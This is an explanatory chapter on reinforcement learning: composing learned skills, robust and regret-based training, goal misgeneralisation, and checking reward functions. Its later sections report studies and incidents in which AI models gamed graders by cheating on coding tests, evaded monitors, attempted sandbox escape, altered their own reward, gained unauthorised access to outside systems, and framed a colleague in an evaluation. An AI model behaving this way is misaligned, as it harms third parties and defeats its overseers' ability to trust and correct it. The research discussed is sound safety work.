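Suppose an agent has one goal a step to its left and another a step to its right. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One learner is trained only on the left goal and the other only on the right.

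| Action | Value to the left learner | Value to the right learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent waits. The next step looks the same, so it waits for ever and earns nothing. Each 0.9 is correct on its own, because an agent that waits once and then goes left does earn 0.9. But the sum of 1.8 requires the agent to go both left and right on its next move. In general, adding the best values gives a total at least as high as any single policy can achieve:

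Σ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents built this way. Each sub-agent has its own reward and learns its own action values, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. They found that the result depends on how the sub-agents learn. With Q-learning, each one updates towards

rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(s′, b)

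which supposes that it will choose the next action itself. This leads to worse behaviour overall. With Sarsa, each one updates towards

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the arbitrator actually takes next, and the agent as a whole learns the best policy. In the example, every step of waiting now multiplies the value of waiting by 0.9 (if each update fully replaces the old value). After six updates the sum has fallen from 1.8 to 0.96, and the agent moves.

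Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed when this failure occurs. If the goals give rewards r₁ and r₂, waiting has a total value of γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent is stuck whenever this exceeds the larger reward. With rewards of 1 and 0.2 and γ = 0.9, waiting has a value of 1.08, so the agent still doesn't move. Breaking ties at random won't help, because waiting has a higher value than any other action.

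Combining behaviours can also fail when reaching a goal doesn't end the episode. Laroche and colleagues give an example with fruit two steps away to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Moving towards one fruit means moving away from the other two, so the summed value of that move is γ + 2γ³, where γ is the discount factor. The summed value of bumping into the wall is 3γ², which is higher for any γ between 0.5 and 1, so the agent chooses the wall.

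The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game with two ghosts and up to 75 pieces of fruit, where each possible fruit position had its own learner. With Q-learning-style values and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it play almost perfectly, but it then had trouble detecting distant fruit when the rewards were noisy. Learners that evaluated the arbitrator's policy also played almost perfectly, at γ = 0.9, and coped much better with noise.

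The proof that this remedy finds the best policy applies only if every learner sees the full state. A learner that sees only its own fruit can't predict where the arbitrator will go next. Laroche and colleagues can't guarantee that such learners converge, although theirs always did.

The remedy has a more serious drawback for a designer who wants to reuse old behaviour. The values now describe one particular combination of goals, so adding a goal or changing a weight makes them all outdated. This makes the remedy a way to divide up training rather than to reuse earlier behaviour. It does make the result easier to inspect. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses it on a robot that chooses where to act in a camera image, and the separate values help explain each choice.

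### Successor features

Successor features let a designer score old policies under new weights, provided the reward is linear in features. For each policy π, the agent learns ψ(s, a), the average discounted feature totals written as μ(s, a) in the conditions for a feasible reward set. The action value under any weights w is w · ψ(s, a). On the campus, a policy that takes the short route has totals of 4 minutes and 10 metres of grass, so the designer can calculate its cost at w = 0.45 as 4 + 0.45 × 10 = 8.5 without running the robot again.

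Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with a rule called generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest single score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ w · ψᵢ(s, a)

The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the values are exact. The rule also makes the waiting agent move. If the agent scores its old "go left" policy with rewards at both goals, moving either way is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. The score never counts both goals at once because it measures a single policy that the agent could follow.

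Doing as well as the old policies may not be enough. Suppose the campus has a third route that takes 6 minutes and crosses 3 metres of grass. It is the best route for any w between about 0.29 and 1, but a robot with policies trained at w = 0.25 and w = 1.5 may never have learned it. Barreto and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε)

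Here φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and ε is the largest error in the action values. If γ = 0.9, there are no errors, and features and weights have length at most 1, then a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2. At a distance of 1 the bound is 20, which is the largest difference in value that any two policies could have, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend the analysis by measuring distance as the largest difference between two tasks' rewards.

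The designer can close the gap by training more policies. On the campus, one more policy, trained at w = 0.5, would be enough for every possible w. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) aims to find a set of policies that allows optimal transfer.

In the 2016 experiments, an agent had to cross four rooms and pick up objects of three kinds, whose rewards changed at random over 250 tasks. With successor features, it earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without them, which in turn earned about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. However, the arm's features were its distances to all 12 targets, so the designer had to know the test targets in advance.

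All the tasks shared the same dynamics, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in a new environment. Suppose it rains on the campus and the short route now takes 9 minutes. At w = 0.3, the stored totals still put its cost at 7, against 9 for the long route, so the robot takes the short route across the grass at a true cost of 12. The error comes from ψ, which describes the campus when it is dry, and not from the weights. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) estimates ψ from observations in both the old and the new environment, and bounds the error in the resulting values with high probability. The robot therefore needs some experience of the new site before it can rely on its old policies there.

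### Composing random policies

Some agents maximise reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, like the demonstrator in Cao and colleagues' analysis of inverse reinforcement learning. Their action values combine more neatly. If the new task is to reach any goal from either of two old tasks, the agent can compute

Q(s, a) = λ log(exp(Q₁(s, a)/λ) + exp(Q₂(s, a)/λ))

with suitable weights on the two terms. *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on a result by Emanuel Todorov, who proved that a related class of problems allows exact composition. The tasks must have the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, no discounting, and rewards that differ only at the goals. As λ approaches zero, the formula simply picks the larger of the two values.

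Satisfying both objectives at once is harder. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* averages the action values learned for each objective to approximate the best policy for the average reward. In simulated reaching tasks, the composed policies moved an arm to new positions and did better than policies composed with another method. The paper also reports training single skills on a real Sawyer arm.

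Averaging can cause the waiting problem again, because halving a sum doesn't change which action ranks first. How severe the problem is depends on λ. The following figures come from solving the two-goal example for an agent that is also rewarded for entropy.

| λ | Time spent waiting, averaged values | Time spent waiting, trained on the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 53% |

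At λ = 1 the shortcut is almost exact, but only because both agents behave very randomly. At λ = 0.1 the composed agent takes about 41 steps on average to reach a goal one step away. This fits the error bound in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which suggests that policies with more entropy are easier to compose, although a designer who wants a robot to move predictably will usually want less entropy.

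*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) drops several of the assumptions by allowing random dynamics and rewards that differ everywhere. It gives an upper bound on the composed policy's regret rather than guaranteeing that the policy is optimal. It still composes tasks within one environment, so a change in the dynamics makes the original values wrong even before they are combined.

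### Goals joined by "and", "or" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) extends exact composition to all three logical operations (AND, OR and NOT). Suppose a parcel robot has learned to reach any covered spot and, separately, to reach any spot near a door. For each task, its ordinary values describe only the route to the nearest acceptable spot. If neither of these two spots is both covered and near a door, the robot has no information about the spot that meets both conditions.

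Their solution is to learn a value Q(s, g, a) for every possible goal g, with a large penalty for ending up at a different one. The agent then combines tasks as follows:

- "A or B" takes the larger of the two values.
- "A and B" takes the smaller.
- "Not A" adds the values for the tasks in which every goal is wanted and no goal is wanted, then subtracts the value for A.

The composed values are exact if the conditions listed for the "or" formula hold and each goal has one of only two possible rewards. After learning two base tasks in a grid with four rooms, the agent could solve 16 tasks without more training. In a version with 40 goals, it needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for a method limited to "or". Initial training takes longer because the agent has to learn about every goal.

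*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that most of the algebra's base tasks are unnecessary. With deterministic dynamics, the best way to reach a particular goal is the same in every task, and only the reward at the end differs. The agent therefore needs two sets of values, one for when each goal is wanted and one for when it isn't. To combine tasks, it works out which goals are wanted and looks up the matching values for each.

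Taking the larger of the separately learned values can select the wrong action when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one direct path gets the robot to the front porch with a probability of 0.8, another gets it to the side porch with the same probability, and failures end at the gate. A ramp always leads to one porch or the other, with equal probability. If either porch will do, the ramp is certain to succeed. But its value is only 0.5 for each porch, so the robot would choose a direct path, which has a value of 0.8. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in the worst case every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action. With 16 goals, there are 65,535 such sets.

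Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested both versions in a grid of 16 rooms where the agent sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. Both versions came close to the best possible return when slips were rare. As the probability of a slip rose towards 0.5, both fell further below it, the original version more sharply. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found composed policies at or close to the optimum in earlier tests with random dynamics, so the worst case may be uncommon. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof retrained the values for each slip probability, so their test doesn't show what happens when a robot uses values learned on dry ground at a slippery site.

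### Switching from one skill to another

Many tasks need skills in sequence. The Skill Machines framework tracks progress with a reward machine and runs a different composed skill at each stage. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested their shortcut in this framework, where it made composition faster without reducing performance, including on a simulated robot with 60 sensor readings and continuous movement.

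When separately trained skills combine badly, the problem often starts where one skill hands over to the next. Suppose the parcel robot has one skill for reaching the house and another for placing the parcel at the door. The first skill can end at the side gate after 3 minutes or at the front step after 4. Placing the parcel then takes 6 minutes from the gate but only 1 from the step. If the designer trained the first skill to be quick, it goes to the gate, and the delivery takes 9 minutes instead of 5, even though each skill does its own job as well as possible. Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls such a policy recursively optimal, and his algorithm converges to one.

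*A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012) splits the value of a choice into three parts:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward while the chosen action or subroutine runs, Q_c is the reward from then until the current skill finishes, and Q_e is all the reward after that. Leaving out Q_e can lead to seriously poor behaviour, as in the side gate example. Including it can make learning much slower, because Q_e depends on events far outside the skill. Including it also ties the skill to a particular site. At a house with its door at the side, the side gate is the right place to stop, so a robot that learned Q_e at the first house would hand over in the wrong place.

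A change in context, such as the weather, can also trigger a switch. Suppose the robot uses a grass skill in dry weather and a paving skill in wet weather. In light drizzle, the sensor reading may cross the threshold every few seconds, making the robot turn back each time and get no nearer to the door. Requiring a clear change in the reading before each switch reduces this problem but delays the response to real rain. Generalised policy improvement can switch at any step without doing worse than its best stored policy, as long as its values are correct for the current conditions.

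### Contracts between skills

A designer can check a chain of skills without testing every combination by giving each skill a contract. The contract states where the skill may start, the conditions it needs, where it will end and how reliably. For example, a contract might state that "from anywhere within half a metre of the step, on dry ground, the robot puts the parcel on the mat with a probability of at least 0.99." One skill can follow another if every permitted end state of the first is a permitted start state of the second.

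If each of n skills satisfies its contract with probability at least p from every permitted start, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this lower bound is about 97% for three skills but only about 90% for ten. For ten skills to reach 99%, p must be about 0.999. A designer who replaces one skill only has to check that the new one satisfies the old contract.

Because the contract says "from every permitted start", it has to cover the worst permitted start. Suppose the placing skill succeeds in 99% of tests from random positions near the step, and all the failures come from one small patch on the left. If a sloping path at a new site leads the robot to that patch every time, the robot will drop every parcel, even though the test result is still accurate as an average. Success from the worst start is much harder to establish than average success, and the tools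 for establishing it are part of testing the trained system.

The designer must also divide any limit on a whole trip between the behaviours. If the owner lets the robot cross 5 metres of grass, the designer might allow 3 for reaching the house and 2 for placing the parcel. This keeps the total within 5 metres, but it also rules out a trip that crosses 4 metres on the way and none at the door, which the owner would accept. The best division may differ between sites, so a contract that holds everywhere can force unnecessary detours at many of them.

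## Training one policy for many environments

A designer who trains one policy for the whole deployment range also has to choose between the worst case and the average. Suppose she is happy with her reward function and has three candidate policies, whose returns at three sites are shown below. The robot can't tell the sites apart, so it has to use the same policy at all of them.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Average | Worst return | Largest regret |
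|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 8 | 2 | | | |
| Policy A | 10 | 8 | −4 | 4.7 | −4 | 6 |
| Policy B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Policy C | 6 | 5 | −1 | 3.3 | −1 | 4 |

Under the same reward function, policy A has the highest average, B has the best worst case, and C has the smallest maximum regret. Which policy is best therefore depends on the rule for weighing environments. That rule is part of the objective, and a designer who doesn't choose one gets whichever rule her training algorithm uses.

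### How the three rules behave

The average depends on how often the robot visits each site. If it visits sites 1 and 2 equally often, A has the highest average when site 3 gets less than half of all deliveries, and B has the highest when site 3 gets more than half. C never has the highest average, whatever the frequencies. A robot that tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between A and B averages 6.5, 5.5 and −1 at the three sites, which is at least as good as C at every site. Its largest regret is 3.5, so C is the best choice under the regret rule only if the designer rules out this kind of randomising.

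The worst case depends on the zero point of each site's scale. If the designer adds 10 points to every delivery at site 3, whatever the robot does there, the worst returns become 6, 3 and 5, and the rule picks A instead of B. Hadfield-Menell had the same problem with constants in risk-averse planning. The extra points don't change any policy's regret, because the best policy at site 3 gets them too.

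Regret depends instead on the best possible return in each environment. If someone discovers a shortcut that raises this return at site 1 from 10 to 14, the largest regrets for A, B and C become 6, 11 and 8. The rule then switches from C to A, although none of the three policies uses the shortcut. The designer also has to know the best possible return in every environment, and finding it is often as hard as solving the task.

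If the robot could recognise each site, a single policy could earn 10, 8 and 2, and it would be the best choice under all three rules. A sensor that identifies the site may therefore help more than choosing the rule carefully. But training rarely produces a policy that is best at every site, and the rule then determines where the policy falls short.

### Three ways to train

Domain randomisation maximises the average J. At the start of each episode, a simulator draws a random environment, for example by varying the friction of the ground or the layout of a maze, and the training algorithm improves the policy on that environment. The designer's random generator determines the distribution p(c) in J. If the generator picks friction evenly from a wide range, ice is as common in training as dry concrete, and a robot that can't sense the difference will move more slowly on concrete to stay upright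 on ice.

Strict robust training maximises the lowest return:

max over π of min over E of V(π, E, R)

The training concentrates on the environments where the current policy earns the least reward. If one of them is a maze with no way through, every policy earns zero there, and practising in it teaches the agent nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that training this way can leave an agent with the wrong goal when even the best policy earns little in some environments.

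Regret-based environment design solves

min over π of max over E of (V(best policy, E, R) − V(π, E, R))

Michael Dennis and co-workers proposed the method, called "unsupervised environment design", in 2020. It avoids impossible mazes, as does the related rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn a reward. But in unsupervised environment design, the designer already has the reward and is training the policy.

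Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two versions of the algorithm. Both keep a buffer of environments with an estimated regret for each, and alternate between the first two of these steps:

1. **Search.** Generate a batch of new environments, run the current policy in them, estimate its regret and keep the environments where regret is highest.
2. **Replay.** Draw environments from the buffer, train the policy in them and update their estimates.
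3. **Edit.** Make small random changes to the environments just replayed, estimate the regret in the results and keep the highest.

The simpler version, PLR⊥, can only replay environments the generator happens to produce. The other version, ACCEL, adds the third step, so it can also explore environments similar to difficult ones it has found. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, the program estimates regret as the highest return the agent has achieved in an environment minus the current policy's average return there.

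### Goal misgeneralisation

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal despite a correct reward, comes from the platform game CoinRun. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-workers trained an agent by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

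In every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" called for the same behaviour, so the reward didn't favour learning either goal over the other. The lava robot's designer could have solved her problem by adding a term to the reward, but the CoinRun reward isn't missing a term, so the training environments have to change instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Langosco's team prevented the failure by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels.

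A designer can do that if she has already thought of the coincident goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the case where she hasn't and where levels that separate the two goals are rare in training. Returns in their model run from 0 to 1. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the coincident goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. In all other levels, any policy that is best for the coincident goal is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

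Their first theorem concerns training on the average. If α is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best average in training, pursues the coincident goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than β × C of the true return there. This follows because a policy that always pursues the coincident goal loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.9, a policy within one percentage point of the best training score could lose over 90 points in deployment. The theorem shows that training might produce such a policy, but not how likely that is.

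The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its return in deployment is within ε of the best, however the mix of levels changes. In the paper's model, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level and in any mixture of levels. If the agent can't see everything about the level, the possible shortfall grows from ε to ε plus the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve. For the three sites above, that minimum would be more than 3 points, even with a randomised policy.

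The two theorems aren't directly comparable. A policy within ε of the best average can still fail completely in a few levels, while a policy within ε of minimax regret must do nearly as well as possible in all of them. The second theorem describes what the designer would gain if training came that close to minimax regret. It doesn't show that training will, so the experiments matter more than usual.

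### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze, where pursuing a different goal usually led to the same behaviour as pursuing the true one.

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese and a dish are usually in the same place.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns its reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In ordinary mazes there are 3 keys and 10 chests, so it is worth collecting every key. In distinguishing mazes there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and most of the keys are a waste of time.

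They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. For domain randomisation to produce the right behaviour, distinguishing mazes had to make up about 10% of the training mazes in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. Below those levels, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes but pursued the coincident goal in distinguishing ones. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish task.

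The regret-based methods usually found the rare distinguishing mazes and replayed them far more often than the generator produced them. When 1% of mazes were distinguishing, all of these methods trained the mouse to look for cheese instead of going to the corner. The most capable combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, did well in all three tasks even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

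A designer couldn't use that combination on most real problems, because the exact regret values came from a program that solved each maze. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse on keys and chests than domain randomisation. The estimate relies on the best return the agent has achieved, and an agent rarely does well by accident in a maze with only three chests. Suppose the best possible return is 3, the agent averages 1 and its best return so far is 1.2. The true regret is 2, but the estimate is only 0.2, so ACCEL discards the maze the agent most needs to practise.

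The methods also depend on the generator. If it never produces a distinguishing maze, PLR⊥ has none to replay. ACCEL succeeded even then, but only when its edits, such as moving the cheese, could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. Someone still has to build a simulator that allows those edits.

A more serious limitation, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, is that a handwritten reward has to be right in the rare environments. Driving through lava is the best policy under the designer's proxy, so the lava robot has zero regret. A program searching for high regret would therefore skip environments with lava and train the robot elsewhere.

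### Tuning the training reward on extra environments

Sometimes a designer can get a score from an environment without being able to train there. A client might run her agent on a private network and report the total reward, but refuse to share the records of what happened. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, use such scores to adjust the reward for training. The agent trains on

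r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

where r is the original reward, φ lists the robot's sensor readings and its action, and ν is a list of weights. Their method, GERS, has two levels, with a search over ν on top and ordinary reinforcement learning underneath:

1. Train a policy in one environment with the original reward.
2. Draw 60 different lists ν, and train a copy of the policy under each for about 82,000 more steps in the same environment.
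3. Score the 60 policies by their average original reward in 25 validation environments.
4. Move the search towards the lists that scored well, start again from the best of the 60 policies, and repeat up to 100 times.

Eureka searches over rewards in a similar way, but scores each policy in its training environment. The bonus in GERS isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best in the training environment. This is deliberate, to steer the agent away from behaviour that works only in that environment.

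Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four simulated bodies by scaling two physical properties at a time, such as mass and friction, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The figures are average returns in 100 new environments. For domain randomisation, they trained policies directly in the 25 validation environments as well as the original one.

| Task | One environment, original reward | Domain randomisation | GERS |
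|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS roughly matched domain randomisation with much less information about the extra environments, but the shaped reward may not be the reason. GERS trains up to 6,000 policies and repeatedly selects the best on the validation set, which could improve the results even if ν were always zero. Usaratniwart and colleagues say they have not yet tested this. The search also takes up to 490 million training steps, against 50 million for domain randomisation, and they ran only five trials per task. Returns dropped sharply when both physical properties were well above the range used for validation.

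A designer who cares about the worst site could replace the mean in step 3 with the lowest score or the largest regret without changing anything else in the algorithm.

### Many tasks, each with its own grader

Developers of language-model agents train one policy on a large collection of tasks, each with its own grader. For a coding task, the grader may be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. Formally, this is a contextual decision process in which each task is a context c with a separately written reward R_c. When there are thousands of graders, some will be faulty.

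Suppose 90% of the tasks are sound, but in the other 10% the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. An honest agent that solves every sound task scores 0.9 on average. An agent that cheats only on the broken tasks scores 1. An agent that looks for a way to cheat on every task, and does the work only if it can't find one, also scores 1 if the sound graders are secure. The scores therefore can't determine which of these two cheating agents training produces, though they will behave very differently on a new task with a weak grader. Moving the coin in CoinRun made the reward favour the intended goal, but here the tasks that distinguish doing the work from passing the tests favour passing the tests.

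Choosing tasks by regret could make this worse. If a cheating agent once scored 1 on a broken task and an honest agent scores 0, the estimated regret is at its maximum, so the program will keep replaying the task.

Several experiments have found that cheating learned on one kind of task can spread to others. Models that learned to cheat in the testbed of *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cheated on two other coding benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit the grading of code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The experimenters deliberately trained this model to exploit graders, so these figures don't measure how far cheating spreads when ordinary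 training includes a few faulty graders.

Good graders in some environments may not offset a bad grader in another. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on coding tasks that it could cheat on. Without the constitution, this second stage raised the model's cheating from 3% to 38% on a set of test problems that can't be solved honestly. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat on these problems, even when the second stage included other prompts that rewarded following the constitution. They cheated less than the original model on short text tasks that looked nothing like the coding tasks, but automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on code.

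### Anthropic's study of production training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's own training. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to other kinds. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid's team told a model about specific ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those methods worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

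Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested ordinary safety training with human feedback as one remedy for misalignment. The training used chat-like prompts, which cover only part of the deployment range. It reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The other remedy, inoculation prompting, states in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable on this task. Cheating then doesn't break a rule, so learning to cheat is less likely to make the model break rules in general. This reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. It doesn't fix the grader, and the model can still learn to cheat on the task itself.

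### Replications and objections

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four open models and coding-contest problems that had three built-in ways to cheat. When the prompt described these methods and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. When the models' only information about the methods came from invented documents, two of the four learned to cheat.

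The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Models that had learned from documents had average misconduct rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across six evaluations. Most of the increase came from one evaluation that let a model frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. When the experimenters combined documents with prompts, the largest model became significantly less misaligned. The documents alone raised the misalignment of two models before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of the effect. Golechha and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's models or training environments, and either could account for the difference.

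*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the original result more clearly. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level of the models that never cheated. Training a model first on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not protect it from misalignment, even though the model expressed that belief when questioned.

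Dubiński and colleagues object that these remedies may only confine the misconduct to certain contexts. They trained models to write insecure code and then gave them 10,000 examples of good conduct. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they gave some when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the original training.

Inoculation had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, or 21.6% if another model had written the training answers. These experiments trained the model to imitate written examples, whereas Anthropic's models learned by reinforcement learning from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues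 found that both of these differences tend to reduce the problem. Even so, a developer who inoculates against a faulty grader should expect the misconduct to come back most easily in situations that resemble the faulty tasks.

### Conduct aimed at the grader

In August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report on the announcement, Anthropic had paused changes to its production training environments for about a month in April to review them, and found faults in more than 10%, including broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities to cheat.

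To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where it had found cheating or judged it possible. ITmedia reports that in simulations this model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to a similar degree. Because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults, the result is a warning about what concentrated exposure can do, but it doesn't measure the effect of a 10% share.

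Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. The model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see. If this account is right, the misconduct spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks, and the presence of a grader triggered it. That spread is narrower than in Anthropic's 2025 study, where models misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

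In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent that had learned to pursue scores instead of the tasks behind them might behave this way. But METR didn't examine earlier incidents from the agents' training, so it can't establish where the behaviour came from. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards for breaking rules in training could be one factor, but their experiments used a different and much smaller model.

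## Checking a reward function before an agent is trained on it

Anthropic found faulty graders in training environments that were already in use. A designer can catch some faults earlier by checking the reward function before any agent trains on it. The usual alternative is to train a policy and watch what it does, which is slow and can mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that a good reward function can fail this test because the training went wrong, while a bad one can pass because its faults don't show in the test environment.

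### Comparing rankings

One check needs only a person who can tell which of two trips is better. She ranks some trips, and the designer sees whether their returns come out in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measures the match with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

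P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking.

Take a driving reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing.

| Drive | Return | Order by return | Person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
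| Arrives 90% of the time, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Of the six pairs, only the middle two drives are in opposite orders, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If staying parked earned 11 points instead, one pair would again be mismatched and σ would still be about 0.67. But under the first reward, setting off earns more on average than staying parked, even with a 10% risk of crashing, while under the second, never setting off earns the most. The designer therefore needs to check which pairs are mismatched as well as the score.

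Rescaling the reward function does not change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the two trips in each pair start from the same place. Otherwise, the shaping bonus can reverse which trip ranks higher. A designer who covers several sites should therefore compare trips that start from the same place within each site.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water. The participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the ranking came from the task's own score, so it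 had no errors, and the participants never had to write a reward function.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The comparison group could see both returns for every pair, so they could have counted the mismatches with the expert's choices themselves. Seeing a single running score apparently helped a good deal, but with six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, as participants with the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

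Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair it uses

y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

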